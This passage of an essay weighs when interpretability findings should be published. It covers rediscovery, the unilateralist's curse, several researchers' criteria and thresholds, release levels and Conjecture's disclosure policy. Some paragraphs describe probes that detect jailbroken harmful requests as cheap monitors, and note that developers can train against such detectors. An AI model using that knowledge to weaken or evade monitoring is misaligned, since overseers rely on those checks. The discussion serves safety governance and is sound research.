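With a threshold of 3, the laboratory should publish only in the third case, where developers would soon have the finding anyway and safety researchers would not. A reviewer who asks only whether somebody else will find it misses this difference between the two groups. When everybody would very soon rediscover the finding, *a* and *c* are both so small that the drawbacks of secrecy itself, such as lost feedback and hours of review, may be enough to justify publishing.

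Who gains most from a publication also depends on skill. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that when research could be deliberately misused, the biggest gains go to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For an interpretability finding, they might be engineers at a developer that trains large models but has no interpretability team. The strongest laboratories may already know the result, and hobbyists may be unable to use it.

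People tend to overestimate how quickly a finding would be lost among other research. The 2023 post about dual use gives the example of robustness, the study of how to make models cope with unusual inputs. A leading conference in 2022 had only about 50 deep learning papers on robustness, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that year's work. Most of those papers concerned problems with existing products. The post's guess is that only about ten researchers' worth of effort went into the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligence. The field was smaller then, but the reasoning is sound. The reviewer should count the people working on this exact problem for a similar purpose. The post also argues that secrets lose their value quickly and that organisations probably gain little by keeping research to themselves.

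Shevlane and Dafoe raise the more basic objection that a reviewer should exclude the argument that another research group will soon publish the same result. In their view, researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". They do accept that a reviewer should consider whether the people who might misuse a result could discover it themselves.

Suppose five laboratories have the same harmful finding, and each expects one of the others to publish it within a month. Each concludes that withholding the finding would delay its release by at most a month, so they all publish. If they had all held back, the finding might have stayed private for two years. Each laboratory estimated the delay correctly given what the others were going to do, but the finding came out early because they all acted on those estimates.

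This argument is persuasive when the laboratories watch one another or could agree on a norm. It is much weaker when the rival is a company that will publish or build the same thing regardless, because withholding the finding then gives up the benefit of publishing without delaying the rival. A reviewer can apply both the field-wide test and the individual one. If the finding fails the first but passes the second, the laboratory has a good reason to contact the other groups before it does anything else.

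The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, described in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), shows how hard these judgements are. In 1939 Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, and realised that this could lead to an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments. At first he resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, so although he judged the chance of rediscovery well, he misjudged what the rediscoverers would do with it.

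### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups have the same finding, any one of them can release it. Bostrom and his co-authors show that this leads to too many releases even if every group is careful and wants only the common good.

Let the true value of publishing be *V*. Each of *N* groups estimates it with an independent random error and publishes if its estimate is positive. Suppose *V* = −1, so publication is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

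1. A group publishes by mistake if its error is above +1. This happens with probability 1 − F(1), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, or about 16%.
2. All five groups hold back with probability 0.841⁵, or about 42%.
3. At least one group therefore publishes with probability 1 − 0.42, or about 58%.

With ten groups the figure is 82%, even though none of them is reckless and their estimates are right on average. The most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the most optimistic of several estimates is usually too high.

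Sharing estimates helps a lot. If the five groups averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would publish this finding only about 1% of the time, or about 3% if they took a majority vote. But the groups can't always do this, because they may not know who else has the finding, and telling possible holders about it may be the disclosure they want to avoid.

A group that can't talk to the others can still adjust its own threshold. It should imagine that it is the most optimistic group and that the rest have decided against publishing, then ask whether it would still publish. If, in the model, the true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two groups should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With four groups and *V* = −1, the stricter threshold cuts the chance of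 a harmful release from about 50% to 9%. A finding worth +1 would still be published 94% of the time, because only one of the four groups has to exceed the threshold.

A laboratory should check that its situation fits the model before it applies this correction. The curse doesn't arise in the following situations:

- **Publication is beneficial.** Extra groups then make the right outcome more likely, since somebody will publish even if others are too cautious. The laboratory can't know this in advance, but it means the correction should depend on how plausible it is that the finding is harmful.
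- **Nobody else holds the finding.** A group that is certain of this has nobody's judgement to correct for.
- **The groups make the same mistakes.** If they have all read the same arguments and reason in the same way, five opinions are worth little more than one. When half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the 58% falls to about 41%. When all of it does, the figure is back to 16%. The risk of a mistaken release is then no higher than for a single group, but voting no longer helps either.
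- **Any one person can block publication.** This reverses the problem. If five reviewers each have a veto and the finding is worth +1, at least one of them will block it 58% of the time.

The other groups' silence is also weaker evidence of danger than the model implies. They may have kept quiet because they thought the finding was dangerous, but they may also have been busy, protecting a commercial advantage, or unaware that the finding was interesting.

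*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the worry is mistaken, citing the original paper's admission that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Much scientific and social progress began with people who acted despite their colleagues' disapproval. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse brought it closer to the right level. They think this suppression may have mostly disappeared in modern science, where prizes go to whoever publishes first.

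Their reply fits most of machine learning, where careers depend on papers, better than it fits the safety community. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought the forum rewarded caution about capabilities more than was reasonable. A group in which caution earns status may already have a higher threshold for publishing than the model's, and shouldn't raise it again.

### Four proposed criteria

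Hobbhahn and Chan rank types of findings by risk. Foundational insights carry the most risk because they can change architectures or training. Detection methods such as probes carry less, and papers that report another circuit of a familiar kind carry very little.

This ranking is quick to apply and probably right on average about *c*, but it leaves out *a*. If foundational insights are also the most useful for alignment, the ranking identifies which papers need a long review but not which of them to withhold. It also underrates detectors, because developers can train against them, and Prasad and colleagues have already used probes as a training reward. A paper about a circuit can contain something with wider uses, such as the smeared induction heads. There are also large differences within each type. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves expect that a sparse coding scheme for superposition would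 do less for capabilities than an insight that let people decode overlapping features everywhere in a network.

Neel Nanda's question is whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to interpretability. This identifies recipes well, but it passes any finding that helps capabilities through understanding, which is how the main result about induction heads helped the designers of H3. Nanda gives induction heads as an example of the direct effects that concern him, so his question, taken literally, is more permissive than his judgement. The question also flags some tools that may be worth publishing, such as a program that finds broken training tasks. Neither the question nor the ranking includes an estimate of the benefit.

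*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* refers its readers to Nicholas Kross, who called interpretability work dangerous when it makes an AI system more capable without making it more aligned with human goals. He offered four rules of thumb:

- A project is dangerous if it gives a sharper picture of a model's thinking but no reliable way to change it.
- It is dangerous if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train.
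- It is less dangerous if people use it to steer a model's behaviour.
- It is less dangerous if it makes a model that people rely on safer at the cost of some power or generality.

A commenter objected that the definition and the rules don't match. The definition is about a trade-off between alignment and capabilities, but under the rules a single feature is enough to condemn or excuse a project. Kross answered that most interpretability work makes it more efficient to train or use powerful models and both the definition and the rules express this idea.

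The objection is strong, because the rules give the wrong answer when the two effects diverge. The rule about sharper pictures would block an auditing tool that only describes what a model is representing, although such a tool might uncover a hidden goal and stop a release. The rule about steering would allow methods that could have large commercial effects. RLHF, for example, is a steering method, and it made models much more useful as products. The rule about cheaper training would have caught H3, but it would also block a method that made training 1% cheaper and auditing ten times as reliable.

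*The risk-reward tradeoff* has its own rules, which rate research into an AI's values as safer than research into its plans, because developers could feed information about plans back into the model to improve its planning. The rules also rate explanations for human readers as safer than explanations for AI systems, which might use them to improve themselves. Both concerns are reasonable, but the categories are hard to separate in practice. Natural language autoencoders may reveal a value in one passage and a plan in the next. Their output is English that anyone can read, but the auditors who read it in Anthropic's experiment were AI systems.

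Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose replacing much of this judgement with measurement in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Researchers would record how much a method improves a safety score and, separately, how much it improves scores that track general capability, such as accuracy on a standard task. They could then see whether the method improves the balance between safety and general capability. More cautious researchers could look for methods that leave general capability almost unchanged.

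Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, where a model has to notice inputs unlike those it trained on. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones were generally better at this, even though nobody had tried to make them safer. A new method therefore deserves credit only if it detects anomalies better than its accuracy would predict. The same test helps with vague goals like truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, which is a general capability, or by becoming more honest about what it knows. They recommend working on honesty and on calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right.

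This criterion is the best of the four for a method that changes a model, because it replaces an argument about intentions with two numbers. It is much less useful for a paper that only explains a model. The induction-head paper would have scored close to zero on both measures for its main finding, because describing a circuit doesn't improve the model that contains it. The effect on capabilities came later, in an architecture somebody else built, and measuring the present model can't reveal that kind of effect.

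The safety score may itself be a poor guide. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines whether benchmarks for AI agents measure safety separately from capability. The headline score of one benchmark, R-Judge, gives no explicit credit for correctly identifying a safe case, while an alternative score gives none for catching an unsafe one. The paper's main conclusions held under four different scores, but an exploratory result about misalignment depended on which score was used. A laboratory that reports only its most favorable score could make an ordinary capability gain look like a safety gain.

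A researcher who applied the proposal strictly, and insisted on leaving capabilities unchanged, would also reject some good trades. They would prefer a paper with *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0 to one with *a* = 10 and *c* = 1, although the second is better at any threshold below about 9.9.

A laboratory can still use these criteria where they work well. It can reasonably use Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking to decide how many hours of review a draft should get. Reviewers can use Nanda's question to find a recipe that the authors could remove without weakening the rest of the paper. When a method changes a model, the authors can measure both effects and put the results into the ratio. Kross's rules are most useful as prompts for discussion, because a project that breaks one of them may still have a good ratio. None of these criteria supplies *w/v*, so reviewers who agree on every measurement still have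 to decide how much acceleration in capabilities they would accept in exchange for a month of progress on alignment.

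## Where researchers have put the threshold

Few people in this debate have stated a value for *w/v*, so a reader has to infer it from what they say they would publish. Many of the views below date from April 2023, when *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* collected colleagues' opinions and other people added theirs in the comments.

### Publish almost everything

One respondent, who chose to be named only as Richard, thought publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was straightforwardly good. He considered the risk such a low priority that he assumed most people who objected were following a moral rule against advancing AI capabilities rather than estimating the consequences. He was sceptical of inventing new rules for such complicated decisions, and thought anyone who wanted rules should start with bigger questions, such as how the effective altruism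 movement should deal with AI laboratories.

A commenter supplied the argument that Richard left out: capabilities researchers vastly outnumber interpretability researchers. The commenter thought that anyone who still objects to publishing needs a strong reason to think that interpretability in particular helps capabilities, and they hadn't seen one. They did accept that a specific suspicion could justify withholding research. In their analogy, a physicist who realises that nuclear fission could produce a bomb should perhaps keep quiet, but one who withholds ordinary results because of a vague connection with bombs achieves basically nothing.

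In a 2024 discussion, another commenter roughly quantified this by assuming that there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher and that all of them are equally able.

1. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would go about 10% faster.
2. What they contribute by accident, while trying to do something else, should be less than that.
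3. If they stopped publishing and this halved the speed of safety research, the loss would be 50%.

With these numbers, *a/c* is at least 5. If the accidental contribution is 1%, *a/c* is 50, and only someone with a very high threshold would choose secrecy.

The second step is weak because the calculation is about an average researcher's labour, while the worry is about a rare idea that thousands of developers can reuse. A safety researcher may stumble on something that helps capabilities more than most deliberate capabilities work does. People in the 2024 discussion gave RLHF as an example, since it helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product, though whether it sped up progress much is disputed.

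The original commenter also said that researchers who have decided not to work on capabilities can probably ignore the side effects of their work. Another commenter replied that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no such decision. They added that Gwern, an independent writer on AI, didn't seem to be trying to advance capabilities, yet several researchers called him an influence. The first commenter doubted that Gwern explained even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities. The second commenter answered that almost no individual does, but that a whole community's publishing norms might change the speed of capabilities progress by something like 10%.

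This last point is good because it moves the question from one paper to a policy. The first commenter accepted that norms could have a substantial effect, but said they would also substantially affect interpretability, and that the proposed norms were bad on balance. The two also discussed a bet on whether good machine learning engineers would put any of Chris Olah's interpretability papers among the ten most useful things to read. Surveying engineers about this would take little effort and be more informative than most of the exchange.

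The argument from numbers has become somewhat weaker since then. In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin told Nanda that the field had grown from probably a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. *Other interpretability*, an entry in Shallow Review's 2025 survey of safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers in that leftover category alone at 30 to 60. If a paper saves its readers a fixed amount of work, it saves a smaller share of the total work in a bigger field. But capabilities researchers still outnumber interpretability researchers by a wide margin.

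### Choose the research carefully, then publish it

Neel Nanda would publish nearly as much as Richard, but he cares more about which projects researchers choose and what they admire in each other's work than about what they publish. He thinks that if publishing a finding would do harm, its author should probably have worked on something with a clearer benefit for alignment. In 2023 he wanted a field that prized rigorous understanding, and said he would feel sad about one where making models better was the high-status thing to do.

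He worries about research that directly helps capabilities. But he would not try to track indirect effects, such as growing the field or publishing a basic insight that somebody later builds on, because he thinks this is too hard and leaves people paralysed. He wants many academics to join, including some who are excited about capabilities, and accepts that this makes "do no harm" an unrealistic standard. He thought a better understanding of superposition was well worth whatever it did for capabilities. He told newcomers without a mentor to stop worrying, since a first project probably won't produce good research, let alone an accidental capabilities advance.

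Stephen Casper argued in the same collection of opinions that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it at all, because other people may misuse or copy it. If someone does take on risky work, he wants it to be someone who won't profit from the result. AI companies would find this condition hard to meet, since their researchers commonly own company shares.

Choosing projects carefully will mostly screen out those whose danger is obvious, because people know even less about the consequences at that stage than when the paper is finished. Nanda thinks indirect effects are too hard to predict even then. Nobody could have avoided the smeared induction heads by choosing a safer topic, because they were a control inside an ordinary interpretability project. In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was much less confident he could predict which sophisticated techniques would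 be a big deal. He was talking about their usefulness, but harm seems no easier to predict.

Casper's advice also goes too far for a laboratory that can use a finding itself. A detector that other developers would train against may still be worth building, even if it would be bad to publish, as long as the laboratory uses it to audit its own models. Casper says only that avoiding such work is often right, and Nanda's version assumes other things are equal, so both could accept this.

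Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now measures progress on proxy tasks, as he explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and has called on other researchers who share its goals to do the same. A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that researchers have to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric. Its example is a tool that reports that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when nothing in the activations encodes this. Such a tool could be useful without helping anyone understand the model.

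This looks a little like the competition to improve model performance that Nanda feared, but his team's tasks measure whether a tool reveals something true about a model. In the interview he compared interpretability to an X-ray, which is useful even though the doctor treats the broken bone with a cast. Developers already have many ways to change a model's behaviour but very few ways to see what is happening inside it, so he thinks interpretability researchers should concentrate on diagnosis. That focus probably does more to limit the field's effect on capabilities than any publication rule he has proposed.

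### Publish now and close later

Nate Soares instead bases the decision on timing. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guesses that the field is not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thinks it needs to grow, and that secrecy would hinder this. But if interpretability ever succeeds well enough to matter, he expects researchers to find ways to seriously improve capabilities before they have learned enough to save anyone, and he thinks they should stop publishing at that point.

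He would like a network across organisations whose members share freely with each other and commit not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. In his contribution to the 2023 opinions, he said the commitment should last until humanity understands intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. He also said he would create such a community if he had "magic coordination powers", which suggests he knew how hard it would be. He left the trade-off to the researchers, and said that anybody campaigning for secrecy should target open capabilities research long before interpretability.

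In 2023, researchers at different organisations had little infrastructure for talking to each other with some security and trust, and Lucius wanted people to start building it straight away. He suggested proper vetting and non-disclosure agreements, or at least agreements based on honour, plus stronger norms about secrecy. Otherwise, researchers might find something crucial and then lose valuable time working out whom they could tell. A commenter on Soares's post proposed central whitelists of trusted people, communication protocols with several security levels, and possibly a forum off the public internet. The commenter expected these measures to slow research down but thought people should accept that.

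Soares's condition for closing is that an insight could significantly advance the frontier of capabilities, but it is unclear who would notice that this had happened, or how. The obvious test is to try the insight on a large model. People who have promised not to advance capabilities are unlikely to run that experiment, and most of them couldn't afford it. A training team at a large developer could run it, but the team would then already have the improvement and a commercial reason not to mention it. So the members of Soares's network might be among the last to learn that the condition had been met.

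The commenter with the list proposed that researchers stop publishing "once it feels like you're really getting somewhere". Interpretability researchers have felt this before. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) describes the high spirits, and the tens of millions of dollars, that followed early success in reading features from an artificially simple model with 512 neurons. By 2024 or 2025, researchers were confused and miserable again. If the field had stopped publishing then, while it was still optimistic, it would have shut out many of the people who later tested sparse autoencoders and found their limits. Lucius's standard, being able to write something like GPT-2 by hand, would come too late, because anyone who could do that would have reached the dangerous insights some time earlier.

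A more practical sign would be companies starting to use interpretability to train large models, which may already have happened. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026), Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says the company has replicated its Predictive Data Debugging method at the scale of the large open models Kimi K3 and GLM. He thinks interpretability's reputation as a science of toy models is out of date. Goodfire is also extending the method to reinforcement learning, where it aims to identify a feature that the data would strengthen and prevent training from strengthening it. Still, a method can work on a large model without making the best models better, and Balsam has a commercial interest in the claim.

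A network could agree in advance to close when, for example, somebody uses an interpretability finding to make a modern model clearly better or cheaper to train, and the gain holds at two model sizes. H3 would not have met this test, because most of its advantage over an older design disappeared once both had a couple of attention layers. A written test would be easier to argue about than a feeling, but it would come too late for the finding that triggered it and could only protect later ones.

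Another difficulty for Soares is that he wants the field to grow first, but every person who joins without making a commitment makes it harder to close later. The Melbourne mathematician who argued for recruiting academics anticipated this, remarking that real success would dilute the safety community's influence over publishing. A network that asked for the commitment at the start would avoid the problem but grow more slowly.

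Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that the researchers most willing to slow down or stop sharing are those who doubt that alignment will come automatically with capabilities. If these researchers slow down or stop sharing, the people who develop AI fastest and most openly will tend to be the ones who worry least about alignment.

### Keep most of it private already

James Payor thought in 2023 that too much interpretability research was already public. In his view, whole classes of mechanistic interpretability research are about understanding architectures in ways that make them easier to improve. He thought interpretability gives people slack, a margin of understanding over the systems they have, which somebody then uses up by building a larger or more complicated system. He also distrusted the idea of making the field prestigious, because he expected capabilities researchers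 to give the most prestige to the work that helps them most.

Payor's main example was Anthropic's transformer circuits research. This surprised Nanda, who thought interpretability researchers published too little for wide audiences and hoped that excellent work like this would draw in many more people. Payor replied that it draws in people of both kinds, and that it had also inspired Hyena. He preferred to recruit through workshops where the organisers choose the guests.

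He conceded that he liked the circuits work and was glad he'd been able to read it, which the rule he was defending might have prevented. He also said that not much had happened yet in either direction. Asked how sharing within a "local cluster" would work beyond one organisation, he said he mostly meant a single research group, and had no better answer for independent researchers or small organisations. He wondered about a website where authors choose their readers, with legal terms against using the work for capabilities, but couldn't picture it working.

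The most serious objection to his view is that it would harm those outsiders and lose their criticism, which was useful in the case of induction heads.

Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, extended the case for secrecy to nearly everything. Tamsin Leake co-founded Orthogonal, an organisation that works on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason. Leake argued that building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building any superintelligence, and that more people with more resources are attempting the easier task. Leake also argued that a small change can turn an alignment design into a design for something unaligned. Published research will therefore usually help the wrong people more, in Leake's view, and even tiny effects from individual papers add up. Leake said there was no infrastructure for sharing ideas privately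 and suggested that people keep them to themselves.

Leake and the commenter who wanted to publish almost everything both start from the fact that capabilities researchers are by far the larger group. They reach opposite conclusions because the commenter considers how much a paper adds to what each group already does, while Leake considers who will use it. The commenter's reasoning suits findings that save labour once, and Leake's suits findings that every developer can reuse.

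Replies to the post mostly questioned whether alignment researchers have such ideas. Several people said that high-level ideas are easy to come up with, and that developers ignore most of them until someone shows by experiment that they work. Much of capabilities research consists of finding out which ideas are correct. An alignment researcher who is out of touch with the frontier may therefore overestimate how new an insight is, and may never discover the mistake if they are too scared to discuss it. I find this convincing for speculation on a forum, but less so for interpretability papers, which contain experiments, sometimes including ones that alter an architecture and report what happened.

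### What has happened since 2023

Much of the disagreement was about whether interpretability was good enough to matter. One commenter in 2023 said that it would have large effects on capabilities once somebody understood AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, well enough to write out by hand how it chooses moves. The closest example Nanda described to 80,000 Hours falls far short of that, because it involved only one concept, used by the chess-playing program AlphaZero. Researchers found problems that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't, identified a concept it was using, and built a curriculum to teach it to the grandmasters, who felt they had learned something. Nanda said this was a lot of trouble, and knew of no other case of people extracting superhuman knowledge from a model.

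Nanda used to hope that researchers might understand everything important in a model, but he now sees no realistic way to get there. He says he has gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability is an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it is a medium one. So the people who expected the tools to stay too weak for large capability gains have been mostly right so far, though the short convolution shows that Payor's worry had some basis.

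Fewer people expected in 2023 that simple tools would be so useful. Lucius thought that alignment required a deep understanding of networks, which would also lead to capability gains. But when Nanda's team studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests, they found that a simple probe could detect the harmful request even with kinds of jailbreak it hadn't been trained on. The model still represented the request as harmful, and the jailbreak had only stopped that representation from leading to a refusal.

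Probes are cheap enough to run every time somebody uses a model, so a developer could send only the most suspicious 1% of uses to an expensive monitor, which would cut the cost of monitoring by a factor of about 100. Architecture designers learn very little from this, so *a/c* seems much higher for such tools than the "one tech tree" argument implies, which helps the case for publishing them. However, attackers had not yet had much chance to break such monitors when Nanda described them, so *a* could turn out smaller than it looks.

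Interpretability's record of contributing little to capabilities might also end even if the research itself gets no better. A commenter on Soares's post relayed a worry that, as models become more expensive, developers will find it harder to improve them by trying many variations. They might then look for ideas in interpretability papers they would previously have ignored. An interpretability researcher who watched only their own field would miss this change.

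It has, if anything, become clearer that effects are hard to foresee. Sparse autoencoders were a craze for most of 2024, and in March 2025 Nanda's team announced that it was giving them lower priority. But this uncertainty doesn't favour either side. Nanda concludes that people should not try to track indirect effects, while Leake concludes from much the same uncertainty that they should say nothing. More failed predictions won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what to do by default.

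Both sides can cite Nanda's account of wide participation. He says interpretability is so fascinating, and so easy to start without much computing power, that it brought in many people who would not otherwise work on safety, perhaps including him. He also says it has attracted more than its fair share of them. Some of the tools these people use came from big laboratories. Google DeepMind, for example, released sparse autoencoders for its open model Gemma 2 because outsiders would have struggled to pay for them. Making them took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computation as training GPT-3, which a network of small closed groups could not easily have matched.

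Whether a closed community could work is still mostly guesswork. Conjecture wrote secrecy rules in 2022, but they covered one company, while Soares wanted a network across many. The largest interpretability teams belong to companies that also build frontier models, and commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how this affects them. One suspected that Anthropic's team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that help with capabilities. Another thought the team probably chose its own research directions, with the company influencing them mainly through hiring and culture. The first replied that they meant a subtler pressure, the wish to do work that excites one's colleagues. An employee who joined Soares's network would have to resist that wish, and might have to keep their best findings from colleagues who train the models.

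## Choosing the audience, the form and the reviewer

Two reviewers with different thresholds may disagree about publishing a finding but still agree to show it to twenty colleagues. A laboratory can also publish later, leave out part of the work, or release an explanation without the software. It has to choose among these options and decide who must approve the choice.

### Four levels of release

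In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan list four levels of release, in order of increasing effort and readership.

1. **A private document.** The author sends a draft to a small circle of people who would benefit from it and will keep it confidential. The circle usually leaves out newcomers.
2. **A specialist forum.** Hobbhahn and Chan think that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are probably the public venues where the largest share of readers care about alignment.
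3. **A preprint.** A paper on a server such as arXiv also reaches academics.
4. **A conference.** This adds reputation and a much wider and more mixed readership.

They suggest that findings that could greatly advance AI capabilities should first go to a few trusted people and organisations, while findings with little such potential can go to everyone. They also warn that most readers in a large audience will care more about capabilities than alignment, although the alignment researchers may read more carefully.

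The step from the first level to the second is the biggest, because the other three levels are all public and differ mainly in how many people notice the work. Authors don't fully control how many people do. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. The work spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Choosing a forum over a preprint keeps a finding from casual readers, but anyone looking for ways to make training cheaper can search the forums or have a language model read every new post.

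Whether to share a finding can depend on the audience. Suppose that wide publication would bring alignment forward by 0.5 months and capabilities by 0.1 months. Suppose also, for illustration, that a private document would have 60% of the alignment effect and 10% of the capabilities effect, and that a forum post would have 80% and 70%. The table gives the net value in months of alignment progress for reviewers with thresholds of 3 and 10.

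| Release | *a* | *c* | Net value, threshold 3 | Net value, threshold 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private document | 0.30 | 0.01 | +0.27 | +0.20 |
| Forum post | 0.40 | 0.07 | +0.19 | −0.30 |
| Preprint and conference | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.50 |

The first reviewer would publish this finding and the second would not, but both should prefer the private document. Private circulation works only if a few specialists can get most of the benefit. A software library circulated privately might have only 20% of the effect on alignment that it would have if published. The first reviewer would then value private circulation at 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, and should prefer to publish.

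### Delay, omission and separate parts

In 2019, Leibowicz and colleagues simulated review panels that considered an imaginary advance with a paper, code, training data and a trained model. A laboratory can decide separately about each part. An interpretability project has similar parts: the explanation, the code, the trained artifacts (such as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features) and the test cases.

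The part that is risky to publish differs between projects. If the danger is that a designer will build a mechanism into a new architecture, the explanation is the risky part, and withholding the code would achieve little because the designer will write new code anyway. Releasing a dictionary of features for a small open model adds almost nothing to this danger and saves outsiders a lot of computation. If the danger is that people will strip the safeguards from a particular open model, working software is riskier than a general account of the method.

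Participants in the simulation doubted that one organisation could keep a result secret forever, since other laboratories were probably close behind. They found it more realistic to consider delaying publication and how people could use the extra time. They took as their example responsible disclosure in computer security, where researchers who find a bug give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest asking how much lead time a defence needs, and whether a few central organisations could put it in place.

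Delaying publication works well for a finding about how to defeat a model's safeguards, because the developer can change the model before the next release. It works less well for an insight that makes training cheaper, because there is nothing to fix. The delay gives alignment researchers more time, but the insight is just as useful to developers once it is published. Several participants also said that news leaks can force an organisation to publish before it is ready, so a laboratory that delays publication should prepare its announcement early.

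Biologists have more experience with withholding dangerous details from publications. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, an early 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, describes scientists who discovered the source of a new and highly lethal nerve toxin. They left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but shared it with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. They could separate the sequence from the rest of their findings, and they knew who needed it.

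A second case turned out differently. In 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked researchers to remove key methods from a paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. *Science* eventually published the original article, so the request mainly delayed publication. During the delay, leading researchers agreed to pause such work for a year while scientists and officials wrote new safety standards.

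Authors can sometimes cut a detail from an interpretability paper, such as a training recipe in an appendix. More often, readers would use the explanation itself, and cutting it would leave no paper. If a cut leaves an obvious gap, a capable reader may also work out where to look.

### Two open releases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both released large sets of interpretability tools in 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs, which partly reveal the steps a model took to reach an output. Researchers can draw a graph for their own prompt, share it on a website run by the group Neuronpedia, and change a feature's value to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

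The company's main reason was that understanding of AI lags far behind progress in its capabilities, and that open tools would help more people study what happens inside language models. It also hoped that outsiders would improve the tools, and it posted graphs that nobody had analysed yet to encourage them. The graphs for Google's Gemma model depended on components that Google DeepMind had already released openly, which reduced the work needed for this release.

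In *Gemma Scope 2* (posted 19 December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team released tools for every size of its open model Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools include sparse autoencoders and transcoders (networks that imitate part of the model using readable features) for every layer. To produce them, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. The team believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

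The team wanted outsiders to use the tools to audit AI agents and to develop defences against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. It said people had already used the first version to study hallucination, find secret information in a model, and train safer models. It covered larger models because some behaviour appears only in them. Its example was a 27-billion-parameter model helping to discover a possible cancer treatment, which is a capability rather than a safety problem. Tools that work on bigger models are more useful for safety, but also more relevant to people who want to improve those models.

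These are good reasons to publish software, which needs many users, and artifacts that few outsiders could afford to make. But Anthropic's announcement includes no estimate of the effect on capabilities and does not mention a review, so readers cannot tell how the company weighed that effect against these reasons.

Both companies also chose to study open models. Outsiders can now study Gemma 3 in detail but not Gemini or Claude, the companies' strongest models. This protects trade secrets well but does less to limit the spread of the methods, because a rival developer can adapt the same library to its own model.

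### Conjecture's policy as a procedure

Wasil and colleagues knew of no major laboratory other than Conjecture that had disclosed detailed rules for sharing information internally. Conjecture posted its policy in July 2022 and applied it to employees, interns and collaborators.

1. **Assign a level.** When a project starts, its leader and an "infohazard coordinator" discuss what it covers, what people have already written down, who knows about it and who should. They then make it secret (only named individuals may know), private (only certain groups may know, such as the staff of two organisations) or public.
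2. **Presume danger.** Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Anyone may ask for secrecy, and a coordinator who wants to refuse has to justify it.
3. **Write an access document.** This lists everyone who knows about the project and any details they may share more widely. Members treat everything else as secret, and mostly talk about it instead of writing it down.
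4. **Control who joins.** Members can propose a new person and raise objections. The coordinator settles disagreements and can veto even a unanimous choice.
5. **Get approval for release.** Moving a project from secret to private takes the agreement of all its members and the coordinator. Making it public takes the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.
6. **Review the rules every quarter.** The whole company discusses what has gone well or badly, and project leaders update their access documents.

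The coordinator was Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, with three colleagues in line to replace him. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job, but the company promised to be lenient about mistakes. It was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all well-known alignment researchers, as outside approvers, but had not yet confirmed anyone.

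Conjecture also listed five kinds of disclosure that staff should presume to be dangerous. The first three are obvious: code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific theory that leads to such techniques. The other two are revealing that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training, and revealing that it is interested in one. Either would draw attention to the technique. A great many techniques are public, and people who know which ones a competent team takes seriously can skip much of the searching.

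The list is short enough to remember, but it covers only faster training. H3 was faster than a transformer mainly when generating text, so the work behind it might not have been on the list, although the broader presumption about capabilities would probably have covered it. The policy excludes other harms, so a deception detector that developers could train against would need no special treatment.

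### How long a secret lasts

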